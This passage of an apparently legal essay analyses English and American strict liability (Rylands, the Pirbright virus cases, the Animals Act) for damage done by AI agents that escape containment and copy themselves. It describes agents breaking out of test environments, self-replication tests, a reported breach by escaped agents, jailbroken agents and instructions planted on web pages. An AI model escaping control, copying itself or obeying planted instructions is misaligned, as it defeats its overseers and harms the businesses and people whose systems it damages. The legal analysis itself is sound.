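Some escapes could still cause damage that nobody had identified, though perhaps not the dramatic kind people associate with rogue AI. The tannery's solvent was an everyday product, and the spills looked trivial. Scientists could not measure such tiny concentrations until the 1970s, and the water became unlawful to sell because the standards changed. Similarly, an escaped agent might leave thousands of harmless-looking entries in a shared medical database. Years later, a regulator might ban the use of databases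 containing such entries, forcing the owner to rebuild its collection. Until recently, few people would have foreseen that kind of loss. The agent's developer could rely on *Cambridge Water* much more convincingly than a developer whose agents had broken into a hospital.

### Whether publishing safety research increases liability

If a developer is liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage, each paper that describes a new kind adds to what developers may have to pay for. In the example above, the June paper describing a new danger increased every developer's potential liability for later escapes, because a court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known, and a competent developer reads what its competitors publish.

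Claimants already use such material in lawsuits under California's Unfair Competition Law, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a laboratory to say less.

Keeping quiet about a danger it had discovered would not protect the laboratory much, however. A claimant could obtain its internal documents through the courts, and proof that the laboratory knew of the danger would be worse for it than proof that it ought to have known. Outside researchers would also publish many of the same findings, and laws such as SB 53 require some disclosure anyway. Publishing can even help a laboratory in a negligence claim, since it shows that the laboratory was looking for problems and telling others about them.

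The temptation not to investigate at all is more worrying. Before the accident at Sawston, scientists knew little about how solvents such as PCE behave in groundwater. The British Geological Survey discovered this while tracing the pollution, and published its papers between 1987 and 1989. The tannery won at trial and in the House of Lords partly because nobody had done that work earlier. An AI company might therefore conclude that an expensive investigation into strange side effects would only create evidence against it. European product law has a related problem, because it offers a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

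A court could reduce the temptation to stay ignorant by deciding that a reasonable developer of frontier models would have done the research. It would be fair to expect this of a company that spends billions on training, but much less so of a small tannery using the same product as every dry-cleaner. This approach would not help with dangers that even diligent research would have missed. The law would remove the reward for ignorance of those dangers only if it made developers liable whether or not the damage was foreseeable.

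### Weil's proposal and the objections to it

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor whom Filan (2024) interviewed in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, wants courts to read foreseeability broadly. He argues that a developer that knows it cannot reliably control what its model will do should not avoid liability merely because nobody predicted the particular harm.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would destroy both the company and the courts. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's actual loss, in smaller cases where the developer can still pay. This proposal depends on claimants winning those smaller cases. If developers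 escape liability for early accidents because the harm is new in kind, courts will not be able to award punitive damages against them.

One objection is that defining the kind of harm broadly enough abolishes the foreseeability limit. "Harm from a system that its developer could not control" covers almost anything an escaped agent might do, so the test would exclude almost no claimants. Lord Goff considered turning the rule into general strict liability for very dangerous operations, and decided against it. He noted that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had serious misgivings in 1970 about how uncertain such a category would be. He preferred to leave this kind of liability to Parliament, and saw less need for judges to develop the common law where detailed legislation was already on its way. Developers could cite SB 53 and similar laws to make the same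 argument, although those laws do little to compensate victims.

Critics also argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against a danger they have not imagined. This is true of specific precautions, but a developer can also improve its containment, which works against unknown dangers as well as known ones, or decide not to train or keep a model it does not understand. A developer that expects to pay for unforeseeable harm has a reason to consider both. Insurance is a more serious difficulty, because insurers set prices by estimating how often a type of loss occurs and how much it costs, and they cannot do that for a type of loss nobody has identified.

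In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate small, visible accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Such accidents can serve as warnings, so a company that learned to prevent only those might leave everyone less prepared for a large one. He proposes that the formula for punitive damages give heavy weight to how closely the risk of the smaller harm is tied to the risk of catastrophe. That makes sense in theory, but a judge or jury would have to estimate a connection on which specialists disagree.

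Other scholars doubt that AI governance should rely so heavily on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan agrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the common law will largely govern AI development while regulation remains weak. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon effective regulation will arrive.

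Weil writes about American law, where courts apply a similar limit by asking whether the harm came from the risk that made the activity dangerous, as in *Foster v Preston Mill*. An English judge could give him much of what he wants without changing the law. Under *Hughes*, a developer already cannot rely on an agent's strange behaviour as a defence, and a sensible description of the damage would cover most break-ins and lost data. But a judge could not make a developer strictly liable for a kind of damage nobody could have foreseen unless the Supreme Court first departed from *Cambridge Water* or Parliament passed a statute.

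## Foot-and-mouth virus releases: things that multiply, and losses without physical damage

Even a foreseeable loss may go uncompensated if it is purely financial. Two English cases show how this limit works when the thing that escapes can multiply. Both concern foot-and-mouth disease, a very contagious infection of cattle and other livestock, and in both the claimants blamed a research site at Pirbright in Surrey. A virus resembles a self-copying AI agent more closely than water or petrol does, because a tiny amount can cause damage far from where it escaped.

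### The auctioneers and the closed markets

In late 1959 or early 1960, cattle near Pirbright caught foot-and-mouth disease. A research institute there had been experimenting with a virus imported from Africa, and the virus had allegedly escaped. The Ministry of Agriculture closed the cattle markets at Guildford and Farnham. Weller & Co, who held auctions at both, sued the institute for lost profits. Bannister recounts the case in *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*.

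In 1965 Mr Justice Widgery assumed that the virus had escaped and held that the auctioneers could not sue over it. The institute had a duty of care because the virus might infect cattle, so it owed that duty to cattle owners, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. Their claim under the rule in *Rylands* also failed. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), the rule is restricted to "proximate and direct consequences", and the auctioneers had no land that the virus could have reached.

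The auctioneers' loss in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* was foreseeable. The judge observed that an escape of this virus can foreseeably affect almost every business in a farming area, including hauliers who lose work, dairymen who run short of milk and feed merchants who lose customers. He said that the scale of these losses "must not be allowed to deprive the plaintiffs of their rights", but he found no right that the auctioneers could enforce.

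The auctioneers had suffered pure economic loss, because their loss did not result from injury to them or damage to their property. Blackburn J refused to compensate this type of loss in *Cattle v Stockton Waterworks* (1875), where a leaking water main had made a contractor's tunnel more expensive to dig. Using the flooded mine as an example, he said that its owner could sue, and so could a miner whose tools were ruined. But he thought it would go too far to let every miner sue for wages lost while the mine was shut.

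### The farmers whose animals stayed healthy

Foot-and-mouth disease returned to Surrey in August 2007. By then both the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, were working with the virus at Pirbright. The British government and the European Union restricted livestock movements and exports throughout Great Britain, and did not lift the last restrictions until the end of the year.

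Fourteen farmers sued the institute, Merial and DEFRA, the environment department, which had licensed the work. They alleged that the virus had leaked through faulty drains and relied on negligence, private nuisance and the rule in *Rylands*. Seven had lost animals in the official cull. On the last working day before the hearing, the institute and Merial agreed to pay those seven claims in full, without admitting liability, according to the judge's later costs ruling, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (Tugendhat, 2009).

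The other seven claimants had healthy animals they could not move or sell. They claimed for lost sales and milk, extra feed, and disruption to breeding. Some animals also passed their best condition for slaughter during the wait. Mr Justice Tugendhat dismissed all seven claims without a trial, even though he assumed the defendants had been negligent.

Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a note from the barristers who acted for the institute, sets out the judge's reasons. He accepted that an animal that grows too fat or too thin might have suffered physical damage, so a few of the losses were arguably not pure economic loss, but he found those losses too indirect. If these farmers could recover because the restrictions had affected them, he saw no principled way to refuse the hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers whom the same restrictions had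 put out of work.

He also held that the bar on pure economic loss applies under *Rylands* as it does in negligence, because a claimant should not avoid it by giving the claim another name. In any case, nothing from Pirbright had reached these farmers' land, and the government's restrictions had caused their losses.

Both decisions come from the High Court, so the Court of Appeal could depart from them, but it probably would not, because the bar they apply has been part of English law since *Cattle*. American strict liability has a similar limit and covers only physical harm.

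### Tracing copies back to their keeper

In Scenario 3, where an agent spreads from machine to machine, a victim may be many copies away from the developer. The Pirbright outbreak suggests that distance alone need not defeat the victim's claim. CIDRAP News (2007) reported that officials suspected the laboratories within days because the virus on the first farm resembled a strain used about four miles away. According to the BMC, which represents British climbers and walkers, the disease broke out about ten miles from Pirbright in September, and DEFRA thought this was probably the same strain. Scientists then sequenced the virus's genome, linked the September cases to the August ones, and worked out that there must be infected premises nobody had reported.

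Investigators may find a copied model easier to identify than a virus, which mutates as it spreads. Copies of a model's weights are normally exact, so investigators could compare a file from the hundredth machine with the developer's original. This would be harder if the copies retrained or deleted themselves.

Besides producing evidence to trace the copies, the victim must persuade a court that the developer is liable for copies it never kept. Neither foot-and-mouth case decided this, because the auctioneers owned no cattle and the farmers who lost animals settled. The argument for liability is still strong. Blackburn J held the keeper answerable for the "natural consequence" of an escape, and viruses naturally spread from one animal to another. Similarly, a developer that keeps a program able to copy itself could hardly argue that it has no connection to the later copies.

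A matching strain may not identify the keeper, though. The institute and Merial shared the Pirbright site, and their solicitors wrote that each defendant believed any liability lay with one of the others. If a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold identical files, so a match would identify the developer but not the person whose copy escaped. The victim would have to prove who that was even under strict liability.

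### How close current models are to copying themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps in self-replication, and published results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Two of the most advanced models succeeded 60% of the time, according to Hyperight. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, notes that the institute had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The models that Air and colleagues tested in May 2026 copied themselves to other machines, but they had been instructed to.

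Anthropic published its own results in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) struggled to finish. Anthropic still thought small models might be only months from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. It warned that such a program would be "challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

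AI models can already replicate on machines with weak security and are close to being able to do so elsewhere, but evidence that a model would do it unprompted is still lacking. The ability alone would be enough for a court to find that a model was dangerous to keep.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Programs that spread by themselves have existed for decades. In May 2017 one of them, a worm called WannaCry that used no AI, locked computers around the world. The National Audit Office found that it infected 37 hospital trusts in England and disrupted 44 uninfected trusts, some of which had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. Under *D Pride*, the 44 uninfected trusts would be in much the same position as the farmers with healthy cattle.

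### Whether altered or copied data is damaged property

Even the 37 infected trusts would have to show that a change to their data was damage to their property. In the criminal case *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for damaging disks by deleting and altering files on a network used by universities. SCL's *Data as a Form of Property in Commercial Contracts* explains that deleting or altering recorded data was damage if it made the disk less valuable to its owner, but that tinkering with an otherwise empty disk would not have been. It did not matter that nobody could perceive the change without running the computer.

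Parliament has since taken most hacking out of the offence of criminal damage and dealt with it separately, so *Whiteley* no longer represents the criminal law. A civil court could still adopt its reasoning. In *Hunter v Canary Wharf*, a dispute over building work, the Court of Appeal accepted that dust can damage a carpet if it physically changes the fabric and makes it less useful or valuable. Deleting a file also physically changes the disk, by slightly altering the magnetic particles or electric charges that store the file, and makes the disk less useful to its owner.

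A developer would cite *D Pride* in response, where the judge described physical damage as tangible harm to the fabric of the property and refused to recognise an intermediate category of loss merely analogous to it. But a claimant whose records were deleted does not need that category, because the disk has physically changed. The claimant would have a reasonable chance of success, though judges may be less willing to find damage where a developer lost control of a program than where a hacker set out to destroy files.

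Copying data is different because it leaves the owner's disk unchanged. If an agent copies a customer list and leaves the original intact, the loss is purely financial, however valuable the list was. The people named in stolen records might sue for misuse of private information, separately from any claim under *Rylands*. The UK Human Rights Blog mentions misuse of private information as a possible claim against the developer of an escaped agent.

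A business that rents its servers may have no claim under the rule if an agent wipes its records. Wilde (2025) explains in *Horizons of pure economic loss* that the law treats a person without a sufficient legal interest in a damaged article as having only a financial interest in it. The damaged disks belong to the cloud provider, which could sue but may have lost very little.

### Downtime

Whether data counts as property also affects compensation for downtime. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut a factory's electricity cable. The power cut spoiled the metal in the furnace, and the Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damage and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The court refused £1,767 for four more batches the factory could have melted with power, because that loss came from the power cut rather than from the damaged metal.

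If an agent corrupts a company's own files, the company can argue that its downtime is like the £400 loss, because damage to its own property stopped its work. But a company that stopped work because an infected supplier could not deliver has only a loss like the £1,767.

### Personal injury

An escaped agent could also hurt people, for example by interfering with machinery or medical equipment. English judges disagree about whether the rule covers this. In *Read v Lyons*, Lord Macmillan thought that injury claimants should have to prove negligence. In *Transco*, Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann excluded claims for death or injury because they regarded the rule as a branch of nuisance.

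The House of Lords did not need to decide in either case whether the rule covers personal injury. The claimant in *Read* lost because nothing had escaped, and nobody was hurt in *Transco*. Lord Bingham acknowledged that no decision at the highest level had settled the question, and that several earlier cases were against him. In *Miles v Forest Rock Granite* (1918), for instance, the Court of Appeal upheld damages for a man hit on the road by stones from a quarry blast. The stallholder injured by the fairground chair in *Hale v Jennings* also recovered damages.

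In *Rubis*, the Privy Council suggested that the argument from nuisance might be reversed. If the reason for the rule covers victims like the children of Aberfan, the rule cannot be concerned only with land. The judges also noted an allegation in another claim that 44 people had needed medical treatment after breathing fumes from the Nassau leak, but left open whether such people could recover damages under the rule.

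The Privy Council's reasoning is more persuasive, but a trial judge might not feel free to follow it. Two Court of Appeal decisions in favour of injured claimants would carry considerable weight, as would the contrary remarks of senior judges in *Read* and *Transco*. Until the Supreme Court rules on this, an injured person would be wise to plead negligence as well.

### An invented outbreak, with figures

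Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in England and copies itself onto 2,000 computers. One of its victims is a cheese wholesaler that owns its machines. The agent deletes files, copies the customer list and interferes with the cold store's controls, so the cheese spoils. It also starts a conveyor belt without warning and injures a warehouse worker. The wholesaler closes for a week, which leaves its haulier with nothing to deliver. A regulator orders 60 uninfected companies to disconnect from the internet until they have checked their systems.

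The table assumes that a court accepts that code can escape, that the laboratory's work is special and exceptionally dangerous, and that every kind of damage was foreseeable.

| Loss | Amount | Would the laboratory have to pay under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled cheese | £300,000 | Yes |
| Profit the wholesaler would have made on that cheese | £60,000 | Yes |
| Cleanup: removing the agent and restoring deleted files | £200,000 | Only if altered data counts as property damage |
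| Downtime: the wholesaler's other lost orders | £900,000 | Only if altered data counts as property damage and caused the closure |
| Stolen data: business lost because of the copied customer list | £150,000 | No |
| Physical injury to the worker | £250,000 | Unsettled |
| The haulier's lost trade | £400,000 | No |
| Trade lost by the 60 disconnected companies | £3,000,000 | No |

The losses come to £5.26 million. If the court takes a narrow view of both data and injury, the laboratory pays £360,000, or about 7%. If the court accepts that altered data is damaged property, the bill rises to £1.46 million. If it also allows the claim for the worker's injury, the bill is £1.71 million, about a third of the total. The haulier and the disconnected companies lost £3.4 million and would recover nothing under the rule. Proving negligence would not help them, because the same bar applies in negligence.

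The 60 companies might also spend money checking their machines. Transco's repairs to the embankment were a comparable expense, but its claim failed for other reasons, so the case gives these companies little help. After *D Pride*, a court would probably find that the regulator's order, not the agent, had caused their expense.

A laboratory deciding how much to spend on containment would therefore have a reason to discount most of the harm an outbreak could cause. This weakens the argument that liability will make developers careful, especially for an agent that spreads, because one infected company can disrupt many others that the agent never touches.

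Wilde argues that the law's distinction between physical and financial harm no longer suits software. He writes about the Post Office scandal, in which faults in Fujitsu's accounting system led to the prosecution of innocent postmasters, who had no contract with Fujitsu. He also notes that Canadian courts distinguish between types of economic loss. His argument is strong for the postmasters, since Fujitsu built the system for them to use and could have known roughly how many there were. It is weaker for the haulier and the 60 companies, because a developer cannot know in advance who or how many would suffer from an outbreak. Judges have refused such claims for 150 years for that reason, and those companies would do better to insure against closure than to wait for the law to change.

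## Escaped animals and interfering strangers: things that act for themselves

Unlike water, petrol or a virus, an AI agent at least appears to decide where to go, and it may take a step that its developer tried to prevent. The developer could then argue that the agent's decision caused the harm and that keeping the agent was only a background condition. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a similar defence, but England has no such statute. English judges do, however, have centuries of decisions about animals, which also act for themselves.

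### Cattle and tigers

Blackburn J based his rule partly on those decisions. As the Privy Council noted in *Rubis*, his precedents were mostly about trespass, including trespass by escaping cattle. An owner had to keep his cattle in at his peril and pay for the grass they ate if they got out. It made no difference that a cow had gone through the hedge of her own accord, because cattle naturally wander off to eat. An owner was not automatically liable if his animal hurt somebody, since "it is not the general nature of horses to kick, or bulls to gore". But if he knew that the animal attacked people, he was liable for the injury too.

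In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules. It imposes the strictest liability for dangerous species, meaning those not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to do severe damage. The keeper of a tiger must pay for any damage it does, however strong the cage was, and even if he did not realise that tigers are dangerous.

The keeper of any other animal, such as a dog or a horse, is strictly liable under the Act's main provision only if three conditions are met:

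- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- That likelihood was due to characteristics that are not normal in the species, or are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, gives the example of a dog that habitually attacked people carrying handbags. Its owner was clearly at risk of liability, because dogs do not normally do that. Judges found it much harder to decide cases in which an animal behaved as others of its species would in the same situation.

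### The bolting horses in Mirvahedy v Henley

One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through the fences and fled about a mile to a busy dual carriageway, where one crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. Nobody found out what had frightened them. The trial judge held that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had not been negligent, because they had fenced the field adequately.

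Horses do not normally smash through fences, but any horse may if it is frightened enough. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the owners were strictly liable for behaviour that was normal for horses in those circumstances. Lord Nicholls saw policy arguments both ways. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but the risks from ordinary animals are also part of "the normal give and take of life". He thought Parliament had already made the choice and the judges only had to interpret the Act.

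The owners had won at trial on causation, because the judge thought the horses' panic was not closely enough connected with the crash. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), the Court of Appeal reversed him on this point, reasoning that the horses had escaped and run into the car because they were terrified. The owners therefore had to pay because of the horses' own behaviour, which nobody had intended or could fully explain.

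Several judges have since complained that this reading makes the second condition almost meaningless, because one can nearly always say that an animal that hurt someone behaved normally for the circumstances. Lord Justice Jackson said in 2012 that it was "not obvious what purpose the section serves".

### A model with a record of breaking out

The Act does not define "animal", but no court would read the word to include software. A person harmed by an AI agent could use the Act only as a comparison, to show how English law treats the keeper of a dangerous thing that has acted on its own.

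Most AI models in everyday use would be classed with dogs and horses, since vast numbers of people use them and most of the models do no serious harm. A model that a laboratory is testing for its ability to hack, with its safeguards off, is more like a tiger. Hardly anyone keeps one, and it could do severe damage if it escaped. On that view the model's record would not matter, because the Act classifies animals by species, so even a tiger that has never hurt anyone is dangerous in law.

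If a court chose to compare the model to a horse, the case could depend on the model's record. A developer whose model had already broken out of several test environments would know that it had a dangerous characteristic. According to California's Attorney General, OpenAI lost control during testing more than 80 times, which would be a long record by the standard used for horses.

A model's clean record might not protect its developer either. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a quiet horse reared on a road and fell on its rider. It had never reared before, but its keepers were liable because, as experienced horse people, they knew that horses can rear. Similarly, a developer might know from other companies' reports that models sometimes break out of their test environments when given impossible tasks. If it then gave its own model such tasks, it could not rely on the model's previous good behaviour.

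But the keeper must actually know of the characteristic. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow that had just lost her calf climbed over a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and caused a fatal crash. The farmer was not liable, because nobody knew that this cow, or cows in general, could do such a thing. The first developer whose model escapes in a wholly new way might be in the same position. *'Reining in' Mirvahedy v Henley*, a note by the law firm Kennedys, describes a 2021 decision in which the Court of Appeal gave further guidance on what a keeper must know.

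Lord Scott, dissenting in *Mirvahedy*, pointed out that the knowledge condition favours keepers who know nothing about animals over those who know a lot. The same condition applied to AI would expose a frontier laboratory far more than a shopkeeper who had downloaded a model. A laboratory could not easily plead ignorance, since the Act also counts what an employee in charge of the animal knew. If an engineer running the tests noticed an agent probing the network and told nobody, the engineer's knowledge would be enough to make the laboratory liable.

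Rare behaviour raises another difficulty. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse bolted in a type of bridle that was new to it. There was evidence that fewer than 1% of horses react to such a bridle so exuberantly, and two of the three judges doubted that anything so unusual could be a characteristic. A developer whose model broke out in one test run out of 500 might cite those doubts. But a laboratory, unlike a rider with one horse, may run the same model 5,000 times, and at that rate it should expect about ten break-outs.

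A developer might also argue that the dangerous behaviour came from training and so was not a characteristic of the model. In *Gloster v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2000), a police dog slipped his collar and bit an officer who was chasing the same suspect. Lord Justice Pill thought the relevant characteristic was the ability to respond to training, which all Alsatians have all the time, so the second condition was not met. Lady Justice Hale did not share his view, as she explained in *Mirvahedy*, but both judges rejected the claim on causation. Applied to AI, Lord Justice Pill's approach would oddly put a developer that deliberately taught its model to hack in a better position than one whose model picked up the skill unexpectedly.

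Scholars disagree about whether to compare machines with animals. Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues proposed in *Liability in Robotics* (2010) that the law treat robots much like domesticated animals. Johnson and Verdicchio replied in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018) that the comparison is misleading on liability, because people design robots. The law on animals holds the keeper responsible and contains little about the breeder. This gap is serious when a business runs a model that someone else trained, but it matters much less when a model escapes from the laboratory that made it, because the developer is then both breeder and keeper.

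### When a stranger causes the escape

Under the rule in *Rylands*, a defendant is not liable if a third party caused the harm. In *Rickards v Lothian*, the wash-basin case, a stranger had maliciously let the water run. The Privy Council held that the occupier, who was not at fault, had not caused or allowed the water to escape.

The stranger can be a child and need not be malicious. In *Perry v Kendricks Transport* (1956), a bus company had parked a disused coach near some waste land, after draining the petrol tank and screwing on the cap. Somebody removed the cap, and one of two boys threw in a lighted match. The vapour exploded and burned another boy who was approaching. The Court of Appeal accepted that the coach could be a dangerous thing under the rule, but held that the company was not liable because it had no control over whoever had interfered with the tank. Lord Justice Parker said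 that the claimant could still have won by showing that the company should have expected this sort of interference and guarded against it.

In *Northwestern Utilities v London Guarantee* (1936), a gas company's main ran under a street in Edmonton, Canada. City workers dug a sewer beneath the main, which sagged and cracked, and the escaping gas caused a fire that destroyed a hotel. The company had not caused the break, but the Privy Council held it liable in negligence because the work was going on in the open, and a company that piped such dangerous gas through a city should have known about it and checked its main.

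These cases make the rule in *Rylands* much less strict when a stranger causes the escape. Once the defendant shows this, the claimant has to prove something very close to negligence.

Parliament did not give keepers of dangerous animals a defence for the acts of strangers. Hansard (1969) records that, during the Lords' debate on an earlier version of the Bill, a speaker asked what the position should be if an accident was really a third party's fault. The Act as passed excuses a keeper if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, if the victim accepted the risk, and in some cases if the victim was trespassing, but it does not mention strangers.

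The older law on wild animals was just as strict. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a man brought a small dog to a circus against the rules, and it snapped at a passing elephant. The elephant chased the dog and knocked down a booth, seriously injuring Emmie Behrens, one of the performers inside. The Queen's Bench Division held the circus liable even though someone else's dog had provoked the elephant.

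A stranger's act may still relieve the keeper of a domestic animal of liability. In *Jaundrill v Gillett* (1996), a malicious intruder let some horses out of their field, and a driver collided with two of them as they galloped along the road. The Court of Appeal held that the real cause of the accident was the horses' release, not their galloping, so their keeper was not liable under the Act.

### Stolen weights and provoked agents

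A thief who breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights is plainly a stranger. After *Perry*, the developer would be liable for the escape only if it should have expected the theft and done more to prevent it. It would be easy to prove that the developer should have expected the theft, because leading developers publish security policies that treat the theft of weights as a serious threat. Whether it should have done more would depend on how good its security was. A developer that had left the files on a poorly protected server would probably lose, as the gas company did. It would probably win if a foreign intelligence agency had got through excellent defences.

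The developer could also argue that the thief caused the damage by choosing to use the model against someone. People are not usually liable for harm that strangers deliberately cause. But in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff made an exception for a person who creates a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off, such as someone who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed. A model that can break into computers fits that description quite well.

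An employee who leaks the weights is a harder case. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not doing his job. A developer could argue that an engineer with similar motives was as much a stranger as a burglar. The claimant would answer that the company chose the engineer and gave him access.

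Treating AI agents like animals would be much harsher on the developer. A tiger's owner remains its keeper under the Act even while a thief has it, so the owner would still be strictly liable for what it did.

Users who provoke an agent are less likely to count as strangers. In *Hale v Jennings*, a passenger had been tampering with the fairground chair that broke loose. The operator was liable anyway, because he had invited the public onto the ride and should have expected some of them to fool around. Developers similarly invite the public to use their agents, and they know that some users will try to talk an agent out of its restrictions. If a user succeeds and the agent then breaks into another company's network, the developer will find it hard to argue that the user was a stranger. It could argue this more convincingly if it had published the model's weights, because it would then have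 no control over who used the model or how.

Outsiders can also plant instructions on a web page, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. They are strangers to both the developer and the deployer. But the trick is well known, so a company that sends an agent onto the open internet without any protection against it is in much the same position as the gas company.

### Whether the agent is itself a stranger

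In the Hugging Face breach, nobody outside OpenAI released the agents or provoked them. OpenAI could therefore use the stranger defence only by arguing that the agents themselves were the strangers.

*Perry* provides the best support for this argument, because the court did not ask whether the boys were old enough to be blamed or sued. In *Rickards* nobody knew who the stranger was, and an act of God excuses the keeper although no person is involved. A developer could argue that these defences depend on whether the escape had a cause outside the defendant's control. An agent that gets around its restrictions, after its developer has tried hard to contain it, seems to meet that test at least as well as the boys in *Perry* do.

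The usual reply is that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, be sued or have legal duties. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to let an AI system be named as an inventor and observed that it was not a person. This reply is correct but may not be enough by itself, because a storm can be a defence to strict liability even though it is not a person either.

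A better reply draws on the cattle cases. Courts have never excused the owner of straying cattle, or of an escaped tiger, on the ground that the animal chose to get out. The keeper is liable because the animal tends to get out and do harm. A stranger interferes with the dangerous thing from outside, whereas the agent is the dangerous thing, so its own behaviour should not excuse its keeper either. A developer that keeps an agent capable of planning its own escape has taken on the same kind of risk as the animal's keeper.

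Some scholars, including Lai in *Artificial Intelligence, LLC* (2021), have proposed giving agents legal personality, but this might not help developers much. The developer would still have made the agent, housed it and put it to work, so the agent would look more like a contractor than an intruder. Rylands had to pay even though his contractors, who were legal persons, had made the mistakes. A victim could also sue the agent, but would recover nothing unless the law required it to have money or insurance.

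Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the broader claim that an AI system's unpredictability breaks the causal link between the people behind it and the harm. He compares the problem with medical negligence, where courts have found ways to deal with cases in which it is uncertain how a treatment affected the patient, as it often is. The comparison is most useful when nobody can tell whether the agent affected the outcome. If an agent has plainly wrecked a company's files and the only objection is that it acted on its own initiative, the law on animals is a closer match.

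The developer's argument is stronger if someone else takes over an escaped copy. A criminal who finds the copy, retrains it and uses it to attack a bank has done far more than the boy with the match. Under the *Animals Act*, someone who abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one, and a person who takes it in only to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper. If courts borrowed that approach, a developer could not end its liability by disowning a runaway copy, and a security researcher who captured the copy to stop it doing harm would not become liable in the developer's place.

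## The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities

In the United States, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, which older cases call ultrahazardous, is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. The victim of an AI agent would not have to show that anything had escaped from the defendant's land. Scholars disagree about whether developing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous in this sense, and about whether treating it that way would make anyone safer.

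### From escaping water to dangerous activities

American judges were slow to accept *Rylands*. In *Losee v Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and crashed into a neighbour's buildings, and New York's highest court refused to impose liability without proof of negligence.

Cases about blasting did much to change this. Courts readily made blasters pay for rocks that landed on other people's property, but a blast can also do damage by shaking the ground. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (Hamley, 1954), the Washington Supreme Court traced the American doctrine to Blackburn J. It also cited an earlier case in which contractors had to pay for a neighbour's ruined well, although nothing from their blast had entered his land. Once courts accepted claims like that, the danger of the activity mattered more than whether something had crossed from one property to another.

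The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, turned these decisions into a general rule in its Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. The first Restatement of Torts covered ultrahazardous activities in 1938. Section 520 of the Second Restatement, published in 1977, gives judges six factors to weigh. Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, replaces them with two conditions, but some states still use the six factors.

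American law does not require an escape, so Norah Read, who was injured by a shell inside the factory that made it, would not have lost on that ground. But the Third Restatement denies strict liability to people who come into contact with the danger to get some benefit from it. That would probably exclude a company harmed by an agent it was using for its own business, though not a stranger whose computers the agent attacked.

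### The six factors and the two conditions

The table applies the six factors to testing an agent's ability to hack with its safeguards off, as in Scenario 1, and to supplying an agent to customers for office work, as in Scenario 4.

| Factor in section 520 | Testing a hacking agent | Supplying an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Probably, since such agents can break into computers and several have | Usually not |
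| The harm is likely to be great | Depends on what the agent could reach, such as a hospital or a power grid | Unlikely for most tasks |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed | Spending limits and human checks remove most of it |
| The activity is not a matter of common usage | Few organisations do it | Customers use such agents widely |
| The activity is inappropriate to its place | Yes, if the test machines can reach the internet | Rarely |
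| Its dangers outweigh its value to the community | Disputed, since tests also reveal dangers | Probably not |

No single factor is decisive, so two careful judges can weigh the same facts and disagree.

Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not one of common usage. The Third Restatement no longer treats the activity's location and its value to the community as separate factors.

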